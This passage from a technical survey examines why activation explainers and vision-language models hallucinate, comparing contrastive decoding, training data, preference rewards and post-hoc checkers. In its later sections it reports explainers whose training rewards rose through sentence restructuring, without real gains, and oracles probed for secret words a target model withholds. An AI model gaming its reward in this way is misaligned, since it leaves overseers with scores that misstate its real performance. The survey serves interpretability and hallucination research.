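Yin and colleagues tested this explanation with two sham methods that can't reduce hallucination. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities are close. On the random MSCOCO questions, the sham methods reached 87.6% and 89.6%, compared with 88.6% for VCD.

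The other cause is the plausibility constraint. When asked about a cell phone that isn't in the photo, LLaVA-1.5 gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling produces the wrong answer about one time in eleven. The constraint removes every answer below 9.1%, which leaves only "no", as in greedy decoding. On the GQA questions, the constraint alone raised accuracy over plain sampling by 1.2 to 1.6 points, while VCD with the constraint raised it by 1.3 to 2.8. The constraint accounts for nearly all of VCD's gain on the popular and adversarial questions and a little over half on the random ones.

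VCD's original results also look weaker when compared with greedy decoding. Leng and colleagues reported that VCD raised the score from 83.3% with sampling to 87.7%, but in tests by Yin and colleagues, greedy decoding without VCD scored 87.1% with the same model on the same kind of questions. When greedy decoding was used both with and without VCD, VCD made captions worse, raising CHAIRₛ from 21.6% to 25.4%.

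### A correction unrelated to hallucination

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, looked inside LLaVA-1.5 for the correction that VCD is meant to make. They ran 9,000 POPE questions, each with the clear and the noisy image, and used the logit lens to measure how far each layer leaned toward "yes". VCD shifts the answer according to the difference between the two runs at the last layer. The model answered "yes" to 257 questions about absent objects and 3,453 about present ones. A useful correction would push "yes" down more for the 257 hallucinated answers than for the correct ones.

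VCD's shift in the log-odds of "yes" was no better than chance at separating hallucinated answers from correct ones (AUC 0.523, 95% interval 0.49 to 0.55). VCD moved 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further toward "yes", and the average shift was 3.3 log-odds for hallucinated answers and 3.6 for correct ones. The test could have detected a real effect, since an artificial correction that Bendre and colleagues built from a probe's estimate of whether the object was there had an AUC of 0.885.

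The model had the information it needed by layer 8, where a probe could detect whether an object was present. The effect of visual contrastive decoding (VCD) peaked later, at layer 19. But the run on the noised image still held much of the same information, and subtracting its outputs from those of the original run largely cancels what the two share.

Bendre and colleagues also replaced the correction with a single number that they added to the "yes" score for every question. The best such constant gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding and 85.0% for VCD. That result is slightly inflated because they chose the constant using the test questions. But applying VCD's average correction equally to every question gave 86.5%, so varying the correction between questions made VCD less accurate.

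For captions, the table shows the share with at least one hallucinated object (CHAIRₛ):

| Decoding method | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with VCD and the constraint | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

On all three models, the constraint worked better without VCD's correction than with it. Replacing the correction with random numbers of the same average and spread, while keeping the constraint, gave 51.4% on LLaVA-1.5. Noise doesn't remove hallucinations, so the constraint accounts for most of the effect. The comparison shows that VCD's correction added nothing useful.

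Bendre and colleagues conclude that contrastive corrections carry no signal about hallucination. Their data support this better for VCD than for self-introspective decoding (SID), whose second run keeps only the image tokens that get the least attention. SID's correction had an AUC of 0.691. It also favored real objects over hallucinated ones, on average, among the ten most likely words at each step of a caption in all three models. But SID never beat greedy decoding on captions.

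### Newer methods under the same controls

A contrast helps only if it raises the right word more than its rivals. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, measure this directly with 2,000 photos and five candidate objects for each. For a real object g and an absent one h, they compute

margin = [logit(g | v) − logit(g | v′)] − [logit(h | v) − logit(h | v′)]

before any constraint applies. A positive margin means that the contrast favors the real object. Some methods did this consistently, while others made strong corrections that also introduced errors. This helps explain why a larger α improves some methods and harms others.

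The same study also reports separate "yes" rates for present and absent objects. AvisC, which builds its second run by manipulating the visual tokens according to attention, did best by this measure:

| Method | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% |
| VCD | 76.6% | 10.4% | 83.1% |
| SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% |
| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% |

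Adding a constant to every "yes" score can't raise one of these rates and lower the other, so AvisC must do something more selective. But sampling less randomly could produce the same pattern, so greedy decoding is the relevant baseline. SID would rank first if the methods were compared on accuracy alone.

Contrastive decoding can also push answers toward "no". In Jo and colleagues' comparison using greedy decoding, VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5's "yes" rates for both present and absent objects. M3ID cut LLaVA-13B's "yes" answers on POPE from 83.7% to 61.8%, and accuracy rose from 63.8% to 77.5%. That model had been answering "yes" for about 70% of absent objects, so a constant push toward "no" would also have raised accuracy.

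Chen and colleagues found that all five contrastive methods they tested made captions more descriptive. When they started captions with more descriptive wording that named no extra objects, CHAIRₛ rose from 20.0% to 31.7%. A contrastive method can therefore cause hallucinations indirectly, through the adjectives it makes more likely earlier in the text.

Not every new method has been tested with these controls. *Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) hides the most prominent part of the image instead of adding noise. It reports 89.5% on POPE's random questions, compared with 87.6% for VCD and 84.7% for regular decoding, but it includes no greedy baseline or "yes" rates. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) still presents contrastive decoding as effective against object hallucination.

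### Subtracting a blank or mismatched activation

For an activation explainer, v in VCD's formula would be the activation, and v′ would be a blank activation or one from another text. No published study seems to have tested this. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explores a related idea, but it applies NLAs to differences between activations, whereas VCD uses differences between the decoder's output probabilities.

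Much would depend on the second activation. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) explains that what the contrast corrects depends on what the second run has lost, which can include ordinary language ability. This makes a blank activation risky. An activation oracle normally divides the activation by its length, which is impossible for a vector of zeros, and leaving the activation out gives the oracle an input unlike those in its training. The oracle might just answer "No" more often, as LLaVA-1.5 did with noisy images.

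An activation from an unrelated text is at least a normal input. Several such activations would estimate the prior better than one, and *CRoPS* (2026) provides a formula for subtracting several runs. An activation from a similar text, such as one about another awards ceremony, would cancel more of the shared topic and leave more of what is specific to the original text.

The contrast can't help when the activation lacks the detail. Both runs then give each host's name the same probability, and the formula reduces to

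(1 + α) · log P(w) − α · log P(w) = log P(w)

The decoder would name Steve Martin exactly as often as before. This may usually happen with the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, since probes found few specific facts in its activations. To reduce such guesses, the decoder would need a way to leave the name out. Huang describes a captioning-style contrast for text models that adds a third run in which the model is prompted to abstain.

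The method is best suited to an explainer that picks up a detail from the activation but doesn't state it. Bersia and Gaintseva note that an oracle may give the correct word a nontrivial probability and still write something else. However, the plausibility constraint excludes any word whose probability is less than β times that of the most likely word. In the arithmetic test where an oracle kept answering 10 and 12, if "10" were the most likely answer at 40% and β were 0.1, the correct answer would need a probability of at least 4% to remain a candidate.

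If the explainer hardly reacts to the activation, contrastive decoding may even do harm. *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (2026) describes a similar failure in a speech recognizer trained to give the same output when parts of the audio were masked. Subtracting the masked run raised the error rate at every strength, because the two runs differed mostly by noise. Contrastive decoding might fail in the same way on the oracle that gave the same verdict on complete and incomplete problems in 53 of 54 cases.

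A word can also depend strongly on the activation and still be false. In Dingeto's story about Mia, "paint" was the wrong activity, but it carried information that the reconstructor used. Contrastive decoding would probably make the verbalizer more likely to write "paint". Huang makes a similar point about text, where removing a passage that gives a wrong date may lower the probability of that date more than that of any other word.

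### An experiment with the necessary controls

A good test would include questions that a decoder can't answer from general knowledge, such as the secret words and the shuffled facts in PersonaQA. It would also include NLA explanations of ordinary texts, where a judge can check each claim. The captioning results suggest these comparisons:

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding without the contrast | Less random word choice |
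| Sampling with the plausibility constraint only | The constraint |
| One constant added to every "yes" score | A change in the yes-or-no cutoff |
| Random numbers with the contrast's average and spread | Any disturbance of the scores |
| Blank, unrelated and similar activations as v′ | The choice of second input |

The researcher should choose the constant using a separate set of questions. This control matters especially for oracles based on Qwen models, which tend to answer "No" even when their scores contain useful information. If the contrast raised their accuracy, it might only have moved the cutoff between "Yes" and "No". Moving the cutoff would be useful, but a constant would do that without a second run.

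Yes-or-no results should include "yes" rates and the number of correct answers that the contrast changed to wrong ones. For longer explanations, the researcher should report false claims together with coverage and length, and calculate the AUC for whether the contrast lowers the scores of false claims more than those of true ones. Comparing names with names and numbers with numbers would keep the topic from determining the result. The AUC for VCD had a margin of about 0.03 with 257 hallucinated answers in the smaller group. For NLAs, the smaller group would probably be true specific claims.

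The pairs of similar texts in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* could be used to test whether contrastive decoding makes explanations more specific to their activations. The activations used in the subtraction shouldn't come from the same pairs, because the contrast would then directly increase the difference that the test measures.

### Stronger injection of the activation

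The nearest thing that researchers have tried on an explainer works at the decoder's input. It is the stronger injection that raised the hallucination score of Bauer and colleagues' oracle from 79% to 85%, where higher is better. They doubled the term that adds the activation v to the placeholder's vector h:

h′ = h + 2 · ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

If the two vectors are perpendicular, the activation's share of the squared length of h′ rises from one half to four fifths. Unlike contrastive decoding, this method doesn't need a second run.

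Bauer and colleagues suggest that language models tend to give all tokens roughly equal weight, whereas an oracle's whole answer may depend on a single placeholder. A stronger signal could help counteract this. They are less certain about strengthening the injection than about their other changes, and it had a small effect on the oracle's general performance. Swapping in activations from other texts at both strengths would show whether the stronger injection makes the answers depend more on the activation.

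## Training data and rewards that encourage or discourage guessing

Contrastive decoding can't help when an activation lacks the requested detail. An explainer has to learn in training to leave out the host's name in such cases. Most explainers have learned to guess instead, because nearly all their training answers supply whatever the question asks for.

### True answers that teach guessing

In supervised training, the decoder gets vectors and a prompt, and each step makes the correct answer more probable. If the decoder can't tell some of the vectors apart, the loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each answer occurs among those vectors.

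Suppose the training data include 100 activations from texts about awards ceremonies, and the question is always who hosted. None of the activations contains the host's name, but every training answer is true of its text. Twenty answers name Steve Martin, five name Carl Reiner, and the other 75 each name somebody different. The best possible decoder then gives Steve Martin a probability of 20%, Carl Reiner 5% and each of the others 1%. It's right 20% of the time if it always picks the most likely name, and 5% of the time if it samples from these probabilities. It always gives a name, because every training answer does. More data of the same kind would only make its probabilities more exact.

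Captioning data have the same problem. Text-only GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's training responses from captions and bounding-box coordinates, without the images, so any color or texture it added was a guess, and LLaVA learned to produce such details. Accurate details can do the same harm if the vision encoder loses them. If CLIP encodes a dog facing left almost exactly like a dog facing right, a caption that correctly gives the direction trains the model to state a direction it can't determine from the encoding.

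Rewards can encourage guessing too. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and leaving the detail out earns 0. If the best guess is right with probability p, guessing pays on average when

p − c · (1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess that might be right raises the expected reward. If the penalty c is 1, a guess raises it only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The guess of Steve Martin, which is 20% likely to be right, lowers the expected reward once c exceeds 0.25. Most of the rewards described below have only a weak penalty for wrong answers or none at all.

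### Questions about absent objects

LLaVA confirms nearly every object in POPE, as one would expect if the questions in its training data are mostly about things in the picture. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with LRV-Instruction, a set of 400,000 visual instructions written by GPT-4, many of which have false premises. Some refer to an object that isn't there, some give a real object the wrong attribute, and others get a fact wrong. The training answer points out the mistake. Two vision-language models fine-tuned on this data hallucinated less, and a balanced mix of true and false premises worked best.

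The balance between "yes" and "no" answers matters because a model that always answers "no" is as uninformative as one that always answers "yes". The choice of absent objects probably matters too, because a model can rule out a giraffe just by recognizing that the scene is a kitchen, but it has to check the image for a fridge.

### Unsupported answers in explainer training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reproduce an example from LatentQA. A user asks the assistant for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics, then asks whether it has a thought-provoking idea to discuss. The decoder has to describe how the assistant engages the user, and the training answer says that the assistant presents such paradoxes, "sparking curiosity and deeper inquiry". The activation may well contain the topic, but the remark about curiosity would fit almost any friendly conversation. Training on such answers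 rewards the decoder for adding such remarks.

Bauer and colleagues think the answers to LatentQA questions are often hard to retrieve from the activations. If so, the decoder can do well mainly by recovering the text, and it has to guess when the information isn't there. They also object that the questions concern the details of a prompt rather than the target model's own reasoning.

Predicting nearby text, the largest part of an activation oracle's training, may encourage guessing even more. A few activations rarely determine the exact words, so the oracle learns to fill in likely ones. But removing this task would also make the oracle worse in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues compared oracles trained on two sets of 400,000 examples each, and the oracle trained with 60% of its examples devoted to predicting nearby text did better on most tests than the one trained without any.

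NLAs learn their style from Claude's summaries of ordinary texts. The prompt for these summaries asks for the four or five features most important to a language model for predicting the next words. It invites Claude to quote examples, and the last feature must describe how the text ends. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' example, the text breaks off in the middle of the word "Joseon". Claude's summary gives the date of some arrests, quotes a question from earlier in the text, and notes that a certain title has already appeared twice. The final token's activation may not hold the date or the quotation, in which case the verbalizer learns to make up likely ones.

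Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. They also found that the summaries kept their style of short paragraphs with bold headings through reinforcement learning. The habit of quoting may have lasted too.

### Questions about what the model writes next

Bauer and colleagues replaced LatentQA with questions about on-policy data, meaning chains of thought that the target model wrote itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits each chain of thought into a beginning and an end, then writes a question about the end. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the beginning but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on that text. The oracle gets only those activations.

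This makes text inversion less useful, since the answer isn't in the text behind the activations. When the team changed only this part of the training, the oracle gave more specific answers and did better across AObench. Also using the target model's own writing for the text-prediction task added only a small gain. The team says that all its changes together marginally improved capability and hallucination and significantly reduced vagueness.

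The new questions probably still train some guessing. Sonnet reads only the text, not the activations, when it judges whether a question is answerable. The target model also samples its words, so the same beginning can lead to several endings. If it would check its arithmetic in 60% of cases and try another method in the rest, the activation may not determine which will happen. The training answer gives only the ending that occurred. An answer that described both possibilities would be more accurate about the activation, but it would count as less correct when compared with the training answer.

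### Explainers that never answer "not encoded"

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often answer even when their confidence is low, because nothing in the training taught them to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) reports that asking trained oracles to state their confidence as a number didn't help, since the number gave no useful signal for any oracle tested.

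The obvious remedy is to train activation oracles on answers such as "the activation doesn't contain this", but this seems to be untried. Some of these examples would be easy to make. A researcher could ask who hosted the ceremony and supply an activation from a text about tax law. The oracle could answer correctly just by checking the topic, much as a captioning model can rule out a giraffe when the image shows a kitchen. A text that describes a ceremony without mentioning a host would be a harder case.

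Neither kind covers the case where the text names Carl Reiner but the activation no longer contains the name. An answer key based on the text would list "Carl Reiner", and training on that answer would teach the explainer to guess. To label this case correctly, the researcher needs evidence about what the activation contains. A probe could provide some, but it might miss information stored in a nonlinear form.

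Wrong labels could do lasting damage to an explainer. Bersia and Gaintseva found that oracles became worse at naming a secret word when it was present throughout their training. Even when close clues and associated words counted as correct, these oracles succeeded only 51% of the time in the clearest case, compared with 99% for the oracle trained on the unmodified model. If researchers trained an explainer to answer "not encoded" about information that was there, it might become similarly bad at reporting that information.

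Dingeto tried explicit negative supervision on an NLA for the version of Pythia-160M trained with RECAP, but the NLA was still less accurate than a probe at identifying the chosen words.

### Preference training for captions

Supervised training shows a model what to write. Preference training also shows it what not to write, by giving it a better and a worse response to the same input. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO). If z⁺ is the better response, z⁻ the worse one, π the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy from before the training, the loss is

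−log σ(β · [log(π(z⁺) / π₀(z⁺)) − log(π(z⁻) / π₀(z⁻))])

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls when the better response gains probability relative to the worse one. If two captions differ only in that one adds a bench, the training mostly affects the bench.

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used pairs much like this. People corrected the false parts of a vision-language model's responses and left the rest alone, and a variant of DPO gave the corrected parts extra weight. Training on only 1,400 corrected responses reduced the hallucination rate by about 35%. A successor, RLAIF-V, replaced the people with an open model that splits each response into claims and checks them against the image.

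Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO has trouble teaching a model corrected responses it would almost never have written, because DPO keeps the model close to its starting point. They therefore fine-tune the model on the corrected responses before applying DPO.

### How AVPO works

AVPO, the explainer by Zhao and colleagues, applies DPO to activations. Its name stands for Activation Verbalization through Preference Optimization. The training has five steps:

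1. An inverter, consisting of a Q-Former and a decoder, learns to reproduce a source text of up to 64 tokens from the activation of its last token. Its prompt is always "What does this representation encode?"
2. The inverter writes eight candidate reconstructions for each training activation.
3. Each candidate gets the three scores described earlier: gist and detail scores, with Qwen3-32B as both interpreter and judge, and an anchor F1.
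4. The program pairs the candidate that has the highest reward with the one that has the lowest. It keeps the pair if their rewards differ by more than 0.2 and the better candidate's anchor F1 is at least as high. A highly repetitive candidate can't be the better one.
5. DPO trains the inverter on these pairs. Further rounds repeat steps 2 to 5 with new candidates.

The reward for a candidate is

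R = 0.35 · gist + 0.35 · detail + 0.30 · anchor F1

The inverter writes its reconstruction without seeing the user's question, and a separate model then answers the question from the reconstruction alone. Zhao and colleagues argue that this makes errors easier to trace, because a reader can check whether the missing fact was in the reconstruction.

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B activations when the decoder is also Llama-3.1-8B. An output counts as repetitive if at least half of its four-token sequences are repeats.

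| Explainer | Gist | Detail | Repetitive outputs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 0.380 | 0.465 | – | – |
| LatentQA decoder | 0.422 | 0.527 | – | – |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | 0.454 | 0.531 | – | – |
| AVPO before DPO | 0.415 | 0.500 | 0.6% | 27 |
| AVPO after one round | 0.480 | 0.541 | 16.3% | 43 |
| AVPO after four rounds | 0.593 | 0.624 | 28.4% | 49 |

DPO moved the inverter from below two of the three rivals to well above all of them, but more than a quarter of its outputs became repetitive and their average length almost doubled. For activations from the larger Mistral-Small-24B, read by the same model, 55.5% of the outputs were repetitive after four rounds. Different source texts almost never produced identical outputs, so the inverter wasn't just giving the same answer regardless of the input.

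Qwen3-32B supplied both the training rewards and these scores, so some of the gain could come from writing that suits this judge. A test on 250 harmful requests used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge instead. The score for identifying what the user wanted still rose, from 0.64 to 0.77, so the gain is at least partly real.

### How little the reward penalizes inventions

AVPO's reward discourages inventions only weakly. The two explanations of the Directors Guild ceremony got the same detail score, although one added a wrong date and host. If they also get the same gist score, their rewards differ only because of anchor F1, which is 0.60 for one and 0.67 for the other. Anchor F1 has a weight of 0.30, so the difference in reward is 0.02. The program requires a margin ten times as large to form a training pair, so it would never pair these two.

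The anchor F1 can even reward a guess. Suppose m anchors match, and the text and the reconstruction have n anchors in total, so that F1 = 2m / n. Adding one more name or number that is right with probability p changes the expected score to 2(m + p) / (n + 1). This is higher than before whenever

p > m / n = F1 / 2

In the experiments that compared rewards, the average anchor F1 was 0.23 before DPO. For a reconstruction with that score, adding a guess raises the expected F1 if the guess has more than about a 12% chance of being right.

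Those experiments used Qwen3-4B to read its own activations and included one round of DPO:

| Training | Gist | Detail | Anchor F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.254 | 0.335 | 0.232 |
| DPO, gist reward only | 0.363 | 0.422 | 0.201 |
| DPO, anchor reward only | 0.249 | 0.338 | 0.242 |
| DPO, the usual mixture | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.228 |
| Fine-tuning on the better candidates only | 0.257 | 0.344 | 0.245 |

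Fine-tuning on only the better candidates barely improved gist and detail, so training also needed the contrast with worse ones. The usual mixture of rewards left the recovery of names and numbers about the same. The reward for these anchors mainly limited the decline caused by the gist and detail rewards.

In one case, DPO clearly made unsupported details more common. When the Llama inverter read Wikipedia texts from the last layer, its detail score fell after a round of DPO, mostly because 13.4% of its outputs had become degenerate. In the other outputs, it recovered about the same share of the text's names and numbers as before, but a larger share of the names and numbers it wrote were wrong.

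### Patients' names

AVPO's rate of invented patient names was 6% before preference training with DPO and 10% after it, compared with 87% to 99% for the question-trained explainers. The table compares the two AVPO stages with a control in which the question-answering model had no text to read.

| Patient summaries | Before DPO | After four rounds | No text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented a name | 6% | 10% | 0% |
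| Gave the right name | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Age within two years | 49% | 27% | 20% |
| Right sex | 96% | 70% | 70% |
| Main complaint (score) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.11 |

The rate is probably low mainly because the inverter is never given the question. When an explainer trained to answer questions is asked for a patient's name, it supplies one, such as "Ms. Smith" for a Ms. Montgomery. The inverter wrote only that a 45-year-old female had hot flashes and irregular periods, and a second model that read this text answered that it gave no name. The second model also invents no names when it is given nothing to read. The comparison therefore tests the whole two-stage design, including a second model that can decline to answer.

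The scoring also makes the oracle look somewhat worse than it is. In two of the three published examples, it answered "NAME_1", which the scoring rule counts as an invented name. That answer would mislead a reader less than "Ms. Smith", though an honest answer would have been "unknown".

DPO improved the score for the patient's main complaint but made the answers about age and sex much worse. After four rounds, answers about the patient's sex were no more accurate than answers given without any text. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the rewards seldom concerned such attributes. Before DPO, the inverter could read the patient's sex from the activation almost perfectly, so DPO removed information that the explainer had already learned to report.

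### Recovering the text and reading the model

AVPO's reward depends entirely on the source text. The inverter would earn nothing for reporting that Claude took an English-speaking user for a native Russian speaker, or for reporting a secret word that the target model was withholding, because neither is in the text. A perfect AVPO explainer would reproduce the source text, which the researcher usually already has.

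This makes text inversion the training goal. It is still useful for finding out how much of a text one activation contains, and the results show that earlier explainers missed much of that content. But Zhao and colleagues tested AVPO only on facts about the source texts, so the scores don't show that it can report what the target model has concluded or intends to do.

A reward for true claims can have the same bias. Bazzani and Mossing took three NLAs that had finished 500 training steps and trained them for 50 more, with a judge that rewarded claims the text supported and penalized false ones. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate. Using the same reward throughout training had made explanations vague and hedged, but the short final phase avoided this.

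The NLAs got clearly worse on only one test, in which the researchers add a concept to the target model's activations and check whether the NLA mentions it. The judge may have penalized mentions of the concept as false because it isn't in the text. Secret words aren't in the text either, but the NLAs didn't become noticeably worse at revealing them, so the reward doesn't suppress everything that the text leaves out.

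### Rewarding partial information

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* tries to reduce false claims without using the text. In its example, an activation could point left, right, up or down, and an ordinary NLA gets no reward for correctly narrowing the options to left and right. The paper's remedy, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a noisy copy of the activation, from which it has to remove the noise.

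Suppose the activation points right, but the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up. Without an explanation, the reconstructor cannot tell which of the two directions is correct. The explanation "left or right" rules out up, so the error falls and the verbalizer is rewarded. Previously, true but incomplete information like this might have received no reward.

On three open models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in informativeness from ordinary training, with a smaller increase in false claims and fewer writing defects. Its reward still depends on predicting the activation, so a false phrase can increase the reward if it helps the reconstructor. The study acknowledges this and adds that supervision from the source text would pull explanations away from what the activation alone can provide.

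### Rewards that produced no real gain

Bauer and colleagues used DPO to try to make their oracles hallucinate less, give less vague answers and follow instructions better. Training was unstable and often collapsed into a narrow range of answers. They also tried a variant of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question. A judge model scored whether each answer was specific enough to be proved wrong, added insight, followed the instructions and avoided obvious errors. None of this led to significant gains.

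The main difficulty was that the judge often couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. AVPO's judge has an easier task because it compares an answer about a text with the text itself. RLHF-V's annotators likewise had the image to check against. An oracle's judge has to decide whether a statement about the target model's reasoning is correct, often without an answer key. Preference training has worked best where someone could look up the right answer, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that this explains the results.

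Dingeto tried to train the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA without an answer key by rewarding it for claims that the reconstruction depends on. One version trained the verbalizer on its highest-scoring explanations, and the other used GRPO. Both raised the reward, which scored each clause of an explanation, but the separate test that changes one claim at a time showed no improvement. The reconstruction depended on 2.1% of specific claims before training, 2.5% after the first method and 2.0% after the second, at a threshold of 0.05.

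Dingeto attributes the higher rewards to the verbalizer restructuring its sentences. Suppose an explanation has three clauses: the text is about an awards ceremony, Steve Martin hosted it, and it took place in March. If only the first matters to the reconstructor, the score, which is the share of clauses that are reconstruction-dependent, is 33%. Merging all three into "a March awards ceremony hosted by Steve Martin" leaves a single reconstruction-dependent clause, so the score rises to 100% although the explanation makes the same claims. Even if the reward had worked as intended, it would have favored claims that the reconstructor uses, and those claims can be false.

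Methods that learn from an explainer's own samples, including training with rewards, need some accurate samples to reinforce. Another of Dingeto's experiments suggests that these are scarce. When a judge that knew which claims were true picked the best of five explanations, the share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%. Yang and colleagues get around a shortage of good captions by first training on corrected ones. Researchers could correct an explainer's claims about the source text in the same way, but they would also have to know which of the corrected details the activation contains. Otherwise, the corrections would teach the explainer to guess, even though they are true.

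## Checking explanations after they are written

Better data and preference training reduce guessing but don't eliminate it. Some captioning researchers therefore correct captions afterward without changing the model, using a second program to check them against the photo. No checker that good exists for activation explanations, so researchers rely on weaker signs, such as whether an explainer keeps giving the same answer, and on experiments with the target model.

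### Correcting captions with an object detector

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Woodpecker*, describe the best-known correction system, which works in five steps:

1. A language model lists the main objects that the caption mentions.
2. It writes questions about them, such as how many there are and what color they are.
3. An object detector finds and counts the objects, and a visual question-answering model answers the other questions.
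4. The system turns the answers into statements, such as "There is no bench."
5. The language model rewrites the caption to match the statements and adds each object's coordinates, so a reader can find it in the photo.

On 300 of POPE's random questions, correction raised MiniGPT-4's accuracy from 54.7% to 85.3% and mPLUG-Owl's from 62.0% to 86.3%. The "yes" rates, calculated from the published accuracy and share of "yes" answers, show where the gains came from:

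| Model | "Yes" when present, before | After | "Yes" when absent, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 84.0% | 78.7% | 12.0% | 3.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 34.7% | 77.3% | 25.3% | 6.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 94.7% | 78.0% | 70.7% | 5.3% |
| Otter | 91.3% | 78.7% | 46.7% | 5.3% |

The four models' results started far apart and were almost identical after correction, so the corrected answers must come largely from the detector. Three of the models lost some correct "yes" answers because the detector misses about a fifth of the objects that POPE lists as present. Some of these misses may be errors in POPE's labels. In another test, the researchers replaced the captioning model with one that always answers "yes", and 79.2% of the corrected answers were right. All the information about the image in those answers came from the checkers, because a constant "yes" contains none.

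Woodpecker can miss a false relation between two real objects. In an example from *RelCheck* (Patil, Saxena and Andreopoulos, 2026), a cat is wearing a hat, but LLaVA says the cat is holding it. RelCheck adds a model that detects relations between objects, along with rules that compare the objects' positions. On 60 questions about left and right, LLaVA scored 50 points out of 200 without correction, 103 with a Woodpecker-style system and 135 with RelCheck. Across all 240 test questions, the two correction systems disagreed on 35, with RelCheck right on 21 and the other system on 14, a split that could easily arise by chance. If the detector misses an object, RelCheck can't compare its position with anything, and the error may remain.

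Depending on the wording, a detector may also find a "bench" but miss "a photo of a bench". It may also respond to a patch of background. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore queries the detector with four phrasings and checks whether the strongest matches fall in the same part of the image. Removing objects that failed this check lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRₛ from 49.4% to 32.8%. Ren and colleagues prefer an outside detector to self-review by the captioning model, which may repeat the bias that caused the error.

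A checker can also work while the model is still writing. The method in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) examines each object as the model names it. If the object looks doubtful, the system goes back, blocks the word and its synonyms, and has the model continue from there. This cut the CHAIR score on part of the AMBER test by 43.6% while keeping 99.6% of the coverage of real objects, so the improvement didn't come from leaving out real objects. Checking usually adds time. According to *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (2026), correcting a finished caption takes three to five more sequential model calls.

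### What could take the detector's place

An object detector works well as a checker because it examines the same photo as the captioning model and learned to recognize objects separately from it. The candidates for checking an activation explanation all fall short in some way:

| Checker | Uses the activation? | Independent of the explainer? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model with the source text | No | Yes | Can't settle claims about the target model's thinking |
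| Linear probe | Yes | Yes | Needs labeled examples of a property chosen in advance |
| An NLA's reconstructor | Yes | No | Only a weak check on single claims |
| More samples from the same explainer | Yes | No | Can repeat the same mistake |
| Explainer with a different decoder | Yes | Partly | May have a similar language prior |
| Experiments on the target model | Yes | Mostly | Take work for each claim |

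A version of Woodpecker for explanations would be easy to build from the source text and a judge model, but it should label claims that the text doesn't support rather than delete them. Deleting them would remove the invented chronicle from the explanation about Korean history. It would also remove the claim that Claude took an English-speaking user for a native Russian speaker, which was the most valuable part of the explanations that included it.

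*From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) suggests another check that would use the activation. For captions, it compares the probability the model assigns to a whole claim with the image and with a blank input. If the image doesn't make the claim more likely, the claim probably comes from the language prior. The same comparison with and without an activation could catch an oracle's stock answers. But it would share some of contrastive decoding's weaknesses, including the lack of a good blank activation, and it would miss a false word that depends on the activation, like "paint" in the story about Mia.

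### Agreement among ten samples

The simplest check is to ask an activation oracle the same question several times and see whether its answers agree. Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers about each secret word, sampling from the oracle's output probabilities. Without any filter, 46.6% of answers were right. When they kept only the cases in which at least eight of the ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained.

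In 1,000 such cases, about 466 answers would be right and 534 wrong. The filter would keep 194 of them, about 183 right and 11 wrong, so it would remove about 98% of the errors but also about 60% of the correct answers. That tradeoff is good for an auditor who can collect activations from many prompts, but poor for somebody with a single transcript.

To see when this works, suppose that an oracle gives its favorite answer with probability p. The chance that at least eight of ten samples give that answer is

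Σ C(10, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 8, 9 and 10

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of ten.

| Probability of the favorite answer | Chance that at least 8 of 10 samples give it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 93% |

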